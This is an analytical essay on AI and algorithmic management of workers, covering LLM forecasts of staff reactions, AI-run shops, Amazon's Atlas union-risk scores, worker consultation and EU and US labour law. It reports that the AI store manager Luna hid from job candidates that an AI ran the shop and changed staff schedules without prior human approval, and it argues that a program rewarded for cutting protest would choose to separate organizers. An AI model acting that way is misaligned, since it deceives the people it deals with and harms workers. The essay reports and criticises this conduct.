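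Groups of language models also seem to interact differently from groups of people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested models in operations-management experiments and found them more reliable when they responded directly to information about payoffs than when they had to interpret what other agents did or said. One agent that sends confusing signals can spoil the whole simulation. A worker deciding whether a walkout will succeed relies mostly on interpreting other people. Stable groups of neighbours can help people keep cooperating, but another paper reports that fixed networks do not stabilize cooperation among language models (*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*). A simulated workforce might therefore abandon a strike that real colleagues would sustain.

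### AI agents that ran shops and hired people

A few companies have let language models manage a business, which tests how the models treat people as well as what they predict. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The shop lost money, and customers talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic reports that newer models did business much better in the second phase but were still too eager to please. The customers gamed the agent much as drivers game dispatch software, although they were not its employees.

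In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, describes changes to employees' schedules that no human approved beforehand.

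Luna forecast at least one human reaction. Its job advertisements did not mention that an AI ran the shop, on the grounds that this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The forecast is plausible, since Jago and colleagues found that people expect lower status in jobs that algorithms manage. But Luna used it as a reason to withhold something candidates would want to know. Posting one version of the advertisement that mentioned the AI and one that didn't would have tested the forecast, but there is no sign that anyone did this.

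Luna was a lenient manager. According to LobsterBlog's summary of a four-month review by Andon Labs, Luna and Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm, approved every request for time off, including seven with less than 48 hours' notice that left the store closed. LobsterBlog also says that they forgave 27 late arrivals without a warning, but The Next Web reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training. An agent like this would do very well on a count of complaints but badly on opening hours, and reliable staff may come to resent covering for the others.

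One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs asked Luna to find the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit, and Luna then recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In LobsterBlog's account, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only once it was clear that the company wanted it. If that is right, Luna was as accommodating to its owners as it had been to its staff.

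Nobody appears to have measured how the staff reacted. The published figures cover the agents' decisions, and the evidence of employees' reactions is limited to a few remarks to reporters. One worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and was more concerned about Luna's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Another, Felix Johnson, was impressed and "a little jarred" at being hired by an AI, according to Moneywise. Even a survey would have covered only a handful of people in an unusually safe position. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, so nobody's living depends on an AI's judgement alone.

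### A test on real workplace decisions

A better test would ask for forecasts of changes that employers are about to make. Suppose that 20 employers register 200 changes to pay, schedules, monitoring or staffing over a year. Before each one, they file a description of the plan and the site's recent record of quits and complaints. The model then answers three questions:

- How likely is it that quits over the next 90 days will be at least half as high again as usual?
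- How many formal complaints will staff make in that time?
- How likely is a petition, a joint refusal of shifts or a strike within six months?

Every change would have to come after the model's training cut-off, but that alone would not be enough. Vivalt found that seminar abstracts, slides and news reports had disclosed some results before the papers came out, and that the models recalled some findings from papers the study excluded. Private records, such as employers' personnel files, are safer. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), for example, compared a model's forecasts with the unpublished expectations of individual finance chiefs.

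Experienced managers would get the same files and answer the same questions. They should come from other sites, because a manager who has forecast trouble at their own site can help cause or prevent it. The people who carry out the change should not see any forecasts until the results are in, because a warning could lead them to soften the plan.

The simplest forecast to compare a model with is the *base rate*, which gives every change the same probability, equal to how often the event happened in the past. The usual measure for comparing forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose quits jump after 60 of the 200 changes. Forecasting 30% for every change scores 0.21. A model sorts the changes into two groups of 100, and quits jump after 50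 changes in the riskier group and 10 in the safer one. If the model gives the groups probabilities of 50% and 10%, it scores 0.17, which is better than the base rate. If it gives them 90% and 0%, it scores 0.255, which is worse than the base rate, even though it sorted the changes equally well.

Language models are known to be overconfident in this way. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than if they had simply predicted the base rate. Models have since improved, and Vivalt cites the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 conclusion that they had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. It is unknown whether they could also predict people's reactions to decisions better than a manager who has run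 warehouses for 20 years.

Protests would be too rare for a precise comparison. If one change in 50 leads to protest, the test would include about four protests. Chance alone would put all four among the 20 changes that the model rated riskiest only about once in 13,000 tests, but it would put two of them there about once in 20. The test could therefore detect an outstanding forecaster of protest but not a moderately good one.

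A model could also do well by identifying sites where people were going to quit anyway. Testing whether it can predict the effect of a change would require some employers to choose at random which sites change first. The model would then forecast the difference between those sites and the others. Model predictions may also be useful within such trials. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated responses unreliable as a replacement for people and focuses on ways to use predictions alongside data from real participants.

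### Checking that the forecast affects the decision

A model that forecasts resignations well may still choose the rota that causes them. Luna is a small example of how a model can have information without using it, since its attendance policy was in its memory for months without affecting how it handled lateness. The evaluation therefore needs a separate test in which the model makes the decision.

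Evaluators could test this with the shop's figures, in which on-call shifts save $12,000 a month and each extra quit costs $4,000. They would tell the model to minimize the shop's total costs and give it several versions of the file that differ only in the number of extra quits expected from on-call shifts. With one or two extra quits, the model should choose on-call shifts, and with four or five it should choose fixed shifts. A model that always chose fixed shifts to protect the staff, or always chose on-call shifts to cut the wage bill, would be right half the time, so only a switch at the right point shows that the number of quits affects its choice.

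Next, the evaluators remove the number of quits from the file. They ask one copy of the model to forecast the quits and another to choose the rota, without mentioning quits to the second copy. If the first copy predicts four extra quits and the second still picks on-call shifts, the model can make the forecast but doesn't use that ability when managing. Asking it to write a forecast before each decision might fix that, but probably wouldn't help if the model chose badly even when the number was in the file. Reading the model's explanation is a weaker check, because a model can mention staff morale and still make the same choice it would have made otherwise.

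The right answer also depends on whose costs count, so evaluators have to specify this before they can mark a decision as wrong.

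## Employers' use of models that predict unrest

Some employers already try to predict collective reactions, usually with a *union-risk score*, an estimate of how likely staff at a workplace are to organize or strike. The known scores combine staff surveys with personnel records and local data. An employer can use such a score to find a grievance and fix it, or to discourage staff from acting on it.

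### Heat maps and staff surveys

In April 2020, Business Insider revealed that Amazon's grocery chain Whole Foods had scored each of its 510 stores on the risk of unionization and put the scores on an interactive map. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*, the scores drew on more than two dozen metrics, including turnover, racial diversity, employees' "loyalty", calls to a human resources tipline, the local unemployment rate and the distance to the nearest union. Whole Foods wrote that identifying risks early let it send resources to the "highest need locations", as The Daily Beast's *Whole Foods Tracks Stores at Risk of Unionizing With a Heat Map* reports.

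The Verge's account of the documents, carried by TechYes, adds that riskier stores had lower pay, higher sales and more workers' compensation claims. Whole Foods could have used this information to decide where to raise pay and prevent injuries. The map also included a score for "team member sentiment", based on internal surveys about safety, support and respect. The documents described it as "likely to be the first score to improve based on your efforts", but the published excerpts don't specify which efforts.

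Other employers can buy a similar service. Portside's *Companies Are Using Employee Survey Data to Predict — and Squash — Union Organizing*, a reprint of a OneZero magazine article, describes the survey company Perceptyx, which offered a "union vulnerability index" by default. The index drew on 12 million survey responses from earlier clients. It ranked groups of staff, grouped by department, manager, age or length of service, by the share likely to favour a union. Few of the questions had to mention unions, because Perceptyx used answers to statements such as "My manager treats employees with respect" and "I am paid fairly for my contribution to the company". In the United States, asking people directly about a union can expose an employer to legal action, while a general survey attracts less suspicion.

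A client could also see which answers drove the estimate. If the likely union supporters were unhappy with their benefits, the company might improve them. Aaron Crews, who ran data analytics at the employers' law firm Littler Mendelson, told OneZero that a company could "nip it" while staff were unhappy, before they decided that a union was the answer.

Crews also doubted that anyone had enough good data to make these predictions accurate. Workers can favour a union without organizing one. Nearly half of US workers say they would vote for a union, but 6.2% of private-sector workers belonged to one in 2019. As threshold models show, average discontent doesn't determine whether a campaign spreads.

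### Amazon's Atlas scores

Amazon's version, Atlas, became public through a dispute with Unifor, the union at the company's YVR2 warehouse in Delta, British Columbia. *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026) first reported on the documents in June, and fuller accounts followed in September and October. The documents appear to be training material for managers in Canada, with lists of sites based on 2024 data.

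Atlas gives warehouses in the United States, Canada and the UK a "Labour Continuity Score" from 100 to 900. Low scores mean a high risk of a union drive, a sit-in or other disruption, and the documents call higher scores "better". There are five tiers:

| Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Workers are signing union cards, or a campaign is under way |
| 2 | High risk of moving to Tier 1 (scores of 200 to 300) |
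| 3 | Labour activity is possible |
| 4 | Lower risk |
| 5 | No immediate perceived risk |

Breese (2026) reports in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* that the scores use "hundreds of data points", including Reddit posts, answers to internal surveys and past industrial action. Two of the sixteen sites in Tier 1 were in the UK, at Sutton Coldfield and near Coventry. The GMB union had lost a recognition vote at the Coventry site by 28 votes in 2024.

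The press often describes Atlas as AI. Breese calls it an "AI forecasting tool", and Rosenblum's commentary *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (2026) calls it "AI-driven". But the passages that these articles quote from the documents don't show that Atlas uses machine learning. It could be a weighted sum that an analyst calculated in a spreadsheet. Jacobin calls it a mathematical forecasting model and mentions machine learning only for a different system, which analyzes the daily question that Amazon's staff answer at their workstations.

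Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports that the documents describe Atlas as a "labour risk framework" for evaluating workforce issues, union targets and "internal or external labour threats". Leaders can use the tiers for staffing decisions, resource planning and "standard actions" to reduce the risk. Those actions could include repairing equipment or sending people to argue against a union.

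Amazon also recorded what staff at each site were unhappy about. Press (2026), in *Amazon’s Organizing Map*, lists some of the entries:

| Site | Tier | Recorded complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Rock Tavern, New York | 1 | Pay, time off in bad weather, shortages of harnesses, scanners and batteries |
| Pontiac, Michigan | 1 | Safety and leadership |
| Riverside, California | 2 | Required rates for stowing and picking |
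| Chicago | 2 | Favouritism by managers |
| Bessemer, Alabama | 2 | Weekly shifts and attendance |
| Portland, Oregon | 2 | Women's restrooms |
| Woodland Park, New Jersey | 2 | Music playlists and noise |

A separate analysis found that comments on Amazon's internal feedback system were mostly negative in every region over three months. In 60% of North American regions, the most common subject was treatment by process assistants, hourly workers who help supervise others. In its summary, Amazon mentioned a "toxic workplace environment". So the company knew a good deal about its staff's complaints, including some beyond the working conditions that attract outside attention.

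Atlas's accuracy is harder to judge. Amazon places a site in Tier 1 because organizing has already begun, so that list is mostly a record of known events. Workers at Pontiac, for example, had gone on strike in 2023. Tier 2 contains forecasts. Riverside had the lowest score in that tier, 223, and has since had three walkouts. That fits the prediction, but judging the model's accuracy would also require the number of walkouts at the other Tier 2 sites and at sites that Atlas rated safe.

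### The dispute over what Atlas is for

GMB called the technology "Orwellian". Rachel Fagan, one of its organizers, told Breese that Amazon was using it to "outwit or manoeuvre" workers who wanted a union. Garfield Hylton, a GMB member at the Coventry warehouse, had not known Atlas existed until the union told him.

Amazon told Breese that Atlas covers "site/building level activity only" and that the company does not track individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership. Amazon said the tool helps it understand where staff need more support and ensures that it deals with the issues they raise.

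Both parts of this reply are plausible but incomplete. The published scores are for whole sites, and a list that includes broken equipment and restrooms would help a manager who wanted to fix problems. But a site's score can still affect everyone who works there, and Amazon bases it partly on what individuals write and answer. The same training documents also include instructions for managers to find "informal leaders" who can influence their colleagues, and to talk to them often in the hope that they volunteer useful information. Amazon could use Atlas to choose which sites to examine first, even if Atlas never identifies anyone.

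The British Columbia Labour Relations Board has not ruled on whether Atlas is lawful. Unifor wanted to use the documents in complaints about other conduct, arguing that they could help to show hostility to unions. Amazon argued that they were irrelevant. In May 2026 the board agreed and barred Unifor from using them, because the union's original complaints had not mentioned training.

### What Amazon did at Delta

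Press notes that the documents don't show how Amazon responds to a low score. The board's findings about Delta, a Tier 1 site, describe one response to organizing, but nothing published shows that an Atlas score triggered it.

Unifor's drive became public in autumn 2023. In February 2024 Amazon sent a Rapid Response Team, which questioned workers one by one. Amazon said the team was there to find and address workplace concerns. Amazon also phoned staff who were away from work, describing the calls as "wellness checks". The board found that the union campaign was a factor in sending the team, and that the calls were meant to tell employees about the organizing drive.

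After Unifor applied to represent the staff, Amazon increased the number of employees. Managers then discussed sending another 400,000 items through the warehouse, which would justify 50 new hires. Hiring can affect a union's application because the union has to show support from a given share of the workforce. If 480 of 800 workers have signed cards, support is 60%. Hiring 100 people who haven't signed lowers it to 53% without changing anyone's mind or resolving any grievance.

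In July 2025 the board certified the union without a vote. A panel upheld the decision, finding "a deliberate decision by the employer" to dilute support for the union, according to infonews.ca's *Amazon’s bid to overturn B.C. labour ruling on workers’ unionization rejected*. Amazon challenged the certification in court. It also raised pay at its other sites in the area but not at Delta. In a February 2026 letter, the board's vice-chair declared this a breach of the province's Labour Relations Code and ordered Amazon to give Delta workers the same increases (Hanvelt, 2026).

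Amazon withheld a raise from its one unionized site, which seems inconsistent with an aim of sending support where staff were unhappiest. In August the board sent the stalled contract talks to arbitration. The law professor Doorey (2026) pointed out in *The Odyssey* that a pending application by some employees to remove the union could still void any contract. The arbitrator set the terms on 13 November. *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (ABC News, 2026) reports the company's response.

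### Research and advocacy on technology in union campaigns

The sociologist Teke Wiggin studied the failed 2021 union campaign at Amazon's Bessemer warehouse, using documents from the US labour board and dozens of interviews with workers. The journalist Boguslaw summarizes the research in a strongly pro-union article for *The American Prospect*.

Wiggin found that Amazon sent anti-union messages through workplace devices and through the app that staff needed for shifts and pay. It also monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private. But some of its measures during the union campaign improved working conditions. Amazon enforced its quotas less strictly, stopped automatically dismissing people who missed them, and put more human resources staff on the warehouse floor. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting". Software lets a company relax a quota across a warehouse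 almost at once and restore it just as quickly after the vote.

Workers voted against the union by 1,798 to 738. One election can't show that the system of surveillance and discipline was highly effective, though Boguslaw writes that the result proves it. Some workers may have opposed the union anyway, and Wiggin had no comparable warehouse where Amazon left the software unchanged. Bessemer was still in Tier 2 in the 2024 data, so the union's defeat had not ended Amazon's concern about the site.

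*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, draws on 142 documents to identify four common tactics in campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. *Surveillance* includes the Whole Foods map. *Spacing* keeps workers apart, for example by using scheduling software to move union supporters. *Screaming* floods work channels with anti-union messages, and *scabbing* uses technology to replace people who strike.

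The paper shows that these tactics occur in quite different workplaces, but it can't show how common they are, because Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns in which technology was already known to matter. They did not seek out employers' accounts. They also wrote openly in support of unions, and Reiber helped organize the union at Boston University.

In an advocacy white paper from July 2026, Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, argue for new limits on "algorithmic unionbusting", which they define as using workplace technology to "identify, coerce, or oust worker organizers". They take their four categories from Reiber and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence for those categories. The white paper also cites surveys of union organizers in which the share of US union elections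 involving electronic surveillance rose from 14% in 1999 to 32% in 2021. The surveys record what organizers noticed, and they cover surveillance in general rather than prediction.

### Why fewer protests can be the wrong target

In all these cases, people decided what to do with the information. No published case involves a program that arrived at suppression by itself. But rewarding a program for reducing protest would favor suppression whenever it was the cheaper option.

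Suppose a warehouse has unsafe equipment and a 20% chance of a strike that would cost $400,000. Replacing the equipment would cost $50,000 and lower the chance to 5%. Moving the likely organizers to different shifts would cost $5,000 and also lower it to 5%. Replacing the equipment would also prevent $60,000 in losses from resignations and mistakes, but moving the organizers would not.

| Action | Cost of the action plus expected strike cost | The same, plus resignations and mistakes |
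|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Replace the equipment | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Separate the organizers | $25,000 | $85,000 |

A program that counts only the cost of the strike would separate the organizers. If it also counted the cost of resignations and mistakes, it would replace the equipment, but only because those losses are large. If they were $40,000 instead of $60,000, separating the organizers would again be cheaper. An employer that wants to rule out such moves, which may be illegal, needs to forbid them as well as include the cost of the grievance in the program's calculations.

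The usual signals don't distinguish the two approaches either. Calls to a tipline fall when there is less to report, but also when people are afraid to call. Critical posts become rarer if conditions improve or if people lose their jobs over what they post, as some Bessemer workers told Wiggin had happened to them. Frerick and colleagues cite a report that Amazon considered blocking words such as "grievance" and "pay raise" in a staff chat app. If it had blocked them, a model that measured morale by counting complaints in the app would have recorded an improvement even if morale had stayed the same.

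When managers act on a warning and no unrest follows, the warning can look like a false alarm in the training data. The managers may have fixed the grievance, or they may have deterred the organizers. Unless someone records which, a model could learn that whatever they did worked.

### Whether early warning helps workers

Amazon's defence of Atlas has some merit. A worker who needs a harness is better off if the company learns of the shortage before anyone goes on strike or gets hurt in a fall. Many of the recorded complaints look cheap to fix, and some people will report in a survey what they wouldn't tell their manager. An employer that ignored all such signals might learn of the problem only when workers resign. Fear of a union can also give an employer a good reason to raise pay, which benefits workers whatever the motive.

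However, a score of union risk directs help to places where workers might organize, which may not be where they are worst off. Suppose one store has 10 serious injuries a year and is close to a union office, in a town with plenty of jobs. Another has 20, but the nearest union office is 100 miles away and staff are afraid of losing the only work available. A score that gives enough weight to distance and unemployment would rank the first store as riskier. This is the same problem of unequal voice as with school timetables. A separate score based only on injuries and unmet complaints would avoid it.

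Such a score also wouldn't detect harm that people don't resent, such as the lower pay that workers accepted from a rule-based AI in the Minecraft experiment.

Predictions of unrest may also become less accurate once staff know about them. If 30 of 100 workers are unhappy and everyone answers honestly, a survey finds that 30% are unhappy. If half of the unhappy workers give safe answers because they suspect that the company uses the results against a union, the survey finds 15%. This would also leave an employer that used the survey to fix problems with less information.

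Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the US labour board, told OneZero that the legality of these tools depends on "what they do with it". In her view, an employer that offered to fix grievances only if workers stayed out of a union would be more likely to break the law. Amazon's claim about support also depends on what it did with its tool. The company could show whether Rock Tavern got its scanners and harnesses, whether Riverside's rates changed, and whether any improvements lasted after the risk of a union fell.

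An employer keeps control if it can later withdraw an improvement, even a real one, as Amazon could with the relaxed quotas at Bessemer. If the contract at Delta survives Amazon's challenge, however, its terms will bind the company even when its model predicts no risk of unrest. Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026) reports that the contract covers 800 workers, raises hourly pay to 29 Canadian dollars by the end of its term and provides up to 18 weeks of severance pay.

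## Consulting workers and giving them legal rights over the system

The Delta workers won their contract three years after their union drive became public, and Amazon resisted for most of that time. An employer can also ask staff about a system before installing it, and some laws require this. Staff who are genuinely consulted can change the decision, whereas forecasting their reaction leaves the decision to the employer. In the OECD's employer survey, nearly two thirds of managers who use such software also had concerns about its effect on workers, most often because it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

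### The OECD experiment in three German firms

In the OECD working paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez tested consultation with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, which researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and representatives of the works councils, which employees elect to speak for them, then discussed the system's design. They agreed on one that improved job quality and that they believed would preserve the productivity gains.

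Such an agreement is possible because workers can sometimes gain some control with little loss of output. Suppose a system that dictates the order of every task raises a team's output from 100 units an hour to 112. Letting workers choose the order of their next few tasks might lower it to 111, which both sides could easily accept. If output fell to 103 instead, the firm would lose three quarters of its gain and agreement would be much harder. Consultation helps most when the engineers have missed designs that give workers more control while keeping most of the gain.

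The participants judged that productivity would hold up, but nobody measured it on a working production line. Aloisi and De Stefano leave out this qualification when they write that consultation in the experiment "preserved productivity gains". People who have just negotiated a compromise may also be too optimistic about it.

German firms are also a favourable setting. Management there needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors performance, so both sides have experience of bargaining over software. At one German telecommunications company, agreements with the works council require management to consult the council before buying new technology and to outline digital plans for the next two years. In a firm without staff representatives, workers might stay silent rather than agree. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other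 industries and countries.

### Turning people's views into an algorithm

People at a meeting can agree that shifts should be fairer, but an optimizer also requires a weight for fairness relative to other goals. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to turn that kind of agreement into weights. Lee, who also led the 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers, and her colleagues worked with a non-profit that collects surplus food and sends volunteers to deliver it. Its staff, volunteers, food donors and recipient organizations helped to design the algorithm that chooses where each donation goes.

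1. The participants and researchers choose the factors that should count, such as the length of the trip and the poverty rate in the recipient's area.
2. Each participant repeatedly chooses between two possible recipients. A program works out from these choices how much weight the participant gives to each factor. Participants can also write their own scoring rules.
3. Participants look at the resulting models and pick the one that represents them best.
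4. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings in a vote.
5. The algorithm recommends the recipients with the most votes and explains why, and a member of staff makes the final decision.

The vote uses a Borda count, in which an option earns more points the higher each model ranks it. The same method could choose between three rotas. Suppose that three of five employees rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins because nobody ranks it last, even though most of the employees prefer A. A simple majority vote would have chosen A, which two of the five employees rank last. Choosing a voting rule is therefore a decision about fairness, and so is choosing how much weight each group's votes receive.

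Lee and colleagues found that participants were confident in their models, considered the process fairer and got a fairer distribution of donations. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the non-profit's staff had been making decisions. But consultation is easier in a food charity than in a warehouse, because the charity's participants broadly share a goal and none of them depends on the algorithm for a wage.

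*Participatory Algorithmic Management* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar approach to employees' well-being, with 25 shift workers and three managers. It separates a *work preference model*, which covers the conditions a worker wants, from a *managerial fairness model*, which covers how a manager should divide shifts among several workers. The workers built both using comparisons and rankings. Their preferences varied a great deal, but they largely agreed about fairness. If that holds elsewhere, a scheduler should learn each person's preferences, since an average might suit hardly anyone, but could apply one fairness rule to everybody.

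Workers also said the exercise helped them discover what they wanted, just as seeing possible schedules had helped officials in San Francisco. But the study tested ways of asking workers about their preferences, not a schedule built from their answers, so it can't show whether people would quit less often under a schedule that used their models.

### What American union members report

A union contract can oblige an employer to act on workers' preferences. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a survey of 1,634 US union members in January and February 2025. Thirty-eight per cent said their contract had at least one rule on automated management or monitoring. The most common rule, reported by 23%, requires the employer to notify workers before introducing new tools. Eighteen per cent reported a right to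 an explanation of how the employer will use the data, and 12% reported a right to correct the data.

Another 42% of members did not know whether their contract had any such rule, so the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%, assuming the other answers were correct. Unions could find the true share by reading the contracts, but a right to correct data is of little use to workers who don't know about it.

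Nearly half of the members agreed they understood how tracking tools affected their job, while 38% agreed they had meaningful input into how their workplace used technology. About a quarter said they understood the tools but did not have input, which Equitable Growth calls the "knowledge-input gap". Informing workers doesn't by itself close this gap.

Members who reported contract rules were more likely to feel that they understood the technology and had a say in it. The type of rule mattered:

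| Contract rule | Linked to understanding the tools | Linked to having input |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of how data are used | Yes | Yes |
| Right to correct data | Yes | Yes |
| Right to dispute decisions | Yes | No |
| Access to data | No | Yes |
| Limits on what the employer collects | No | No |

These are correlations, as the study notes. A member who follows union business closely is more likely both to know the contract and to feel influential. A limit on data collection may also protect people without their noticing, because they never see the data the employer would have collected. The survey measured what members perceived, so the last row doesn't show that such limits fail.

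Rules were about seven percentage points more common where the union had prepared to strike, and also where it had invited members to bargaining sessions. They were not concentrated in the industries where workers report the most automated management. Retail staff, for example, report a lot of monitoring but few contract rules about it.

### What the EU requires of platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives some of these rights to people who work through apps. It presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The main duties concerning software, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) describe them, are these:

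| Subject | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Information | Tell workers about its automated systems and how they judge performance |
| Human review | Let workers contest significant decisions and have a person review them. Only a person may suspend or dismiss someone |
| Consultation | Consult workers' representatives before changing its systems |
| Communication | Provide a private channel in which workers can talk and organize |

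The private channel could help couriers who rarely meet find out how many others share a grievance. The directive also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, so a platform could not forecast reactions from estimates of its couriers' anxiety or depression, as Zheng and colleagues' model does for call-centre staff. It would have to ask the couriers' representatives instead.

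Self-employed couriers get most of the rights to information and review, but the duty to consult covers only employees' representatives. A platform can avoid this duty by successfully arguing that its couriers are self-employed.

Human review has already proved difficult to enforce. According to OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), an Amsterdam court ruled in 2023, under the EU's older data protection law, that Uber's human review of drivers' deactivations was merely symbolic. The same year, in a case about a bank loan, the EU's highest court decided that a decision can count as automated if the person involved has no real effect on the outcome. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

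A real review can correct many errors. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared. But reviewing individual decisions won't fix a bad rule. If a platform lowers a courier's ranking for missing a shift through illness, a reviewer may find that the software applied the rule correctly. Somebody has to challenge the rule itself, as an Italian union did in Bologna, where a court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalized riders who missed work because they were sick or on strike.

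Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, adds that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws. Most of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU therefore cannot yet rely on national laws that fully implement the directive.

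### The Quality Jobs Act

The directive does not cover a supermarket's scheduling software or a conventional warehouse. The EU's AI Act classifies most AI that performs employers' functions as high-risk, but its requirements fall mainly on the systems' suppliers. The Act also does not cover software too simple to count as AI. Data protection law applies to all employers that process staff data, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts.

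The European Parliament called for action on algorithmic management in a December 2025 resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*. The Commission plans to respond with the Quality Jobs Act, but it had still not proposed the Act at the end of November 2026. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped to do so in early December. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management and AI at work as one of five priorities, and the Act is due to include a chapter on it. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several laws. Pape (2026) wrote in July, in *Towards a quality jobs act*, that it was uncertain whether all five areas would get new measures. The European Trade Union Confederation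 objected, in a statement on industriAll Europe's website, that the Commission was often considering non-binding options.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to make employers assess a system's risks before and during its use, suspend harmful systems and remain responsible for software they buy. Their proposed ban on monitoring union activity would also restrict tools like Amazon's Atlas.

### State laws in the United States

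American states have mostly regulated particular practices. California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to give workers a written description of any quota. It bans quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers who believe a quota has broken these rules can request 90 days of data on their own work speed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed similar laws, but the governor of Illinois vetoed one in 2025.

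These laws depend on what counts as a quota. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon disputed the fines and said it did not have fixed quotas. If a company compares each worker with colleagues instead of publishing a number, workers can't know in advance how much work will be enough.

Legislation on automated decisions has advanced less. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss staff. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and discipline, and has banned uses that discriminate. From January 2027, rules that California's privacy regulator completed in 2025 will require many employers to give notice of automated decisions about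 work and pay, but only if the software fully or substantially replaces human judgement. None of these state laws gives workers a general right to negotiate over how a scheduling or dispatch system works.

### Cost, delay and influence

Consultation takes paid time and can delay the savings from a good system. The supermarket with 40 part-time staff would spend $1,440 on a two-hour meeting for everyone at $18 an hour. If consultation postponed the new rota by four weeks, the store would also lose $7,200 in savings. Each resignation costs $2,500, so consultation would have to prevent four of the five resignations to cover these two costs. With a delay of one week, preventing two would be enough. Most of the cost comes from the delay, so an employer should consult workers while it is still choosing or configuring the software, when discussion need not postpone anything.

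Some decisions come too quickly for workers to be consulted on each one, like the recommendations of a program that moves warehouse staff every three minutes. Staff and managers could still agree in advance on the rules the program must follow, such as how often it may move one person in a shift and who can refuse a move on safety grounds.

Consultation can also leave workers with no real influence. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that this happens when workers hear about a system shortly before its installation, and call for collective bargaining over its design. Boston's survey and Ofqual's consultation failed in a related way, because people commented on principles before they could see their own start times or grades. An employer can reduce this problem by showing staff the rota they would work, offering at least one affordable alternative and publishing what it changed in response. Works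 councils have a stronger safeguard where management can't proceed without their agreement.

However, the power to block a system can favour the workers who are best represented. Long-serving staff on a committee might protect their own weekday shifts and leave the weekends to new hires. Protest is distorted in the same way, because some people have more of a voice than others. Representatives should therefore see how each option affects people who aren't part of the discussion, including those on temporary contracts.

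Workers may also predict their own reactions badly, as Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan argue about attitudes to AI managers. But they know many relevant facts that their employer doesn't, such as when the first bus arrives or how much notice a childminder needs. "Could you get here by 7:15?" is much easier to answer than "How would you feel about this rota in six months?" To help answer the harder question, the employer can agree on the conditions for abandoning the new rota, run it for a trial period, and then ask again. The second survey should include people who left during the trial.
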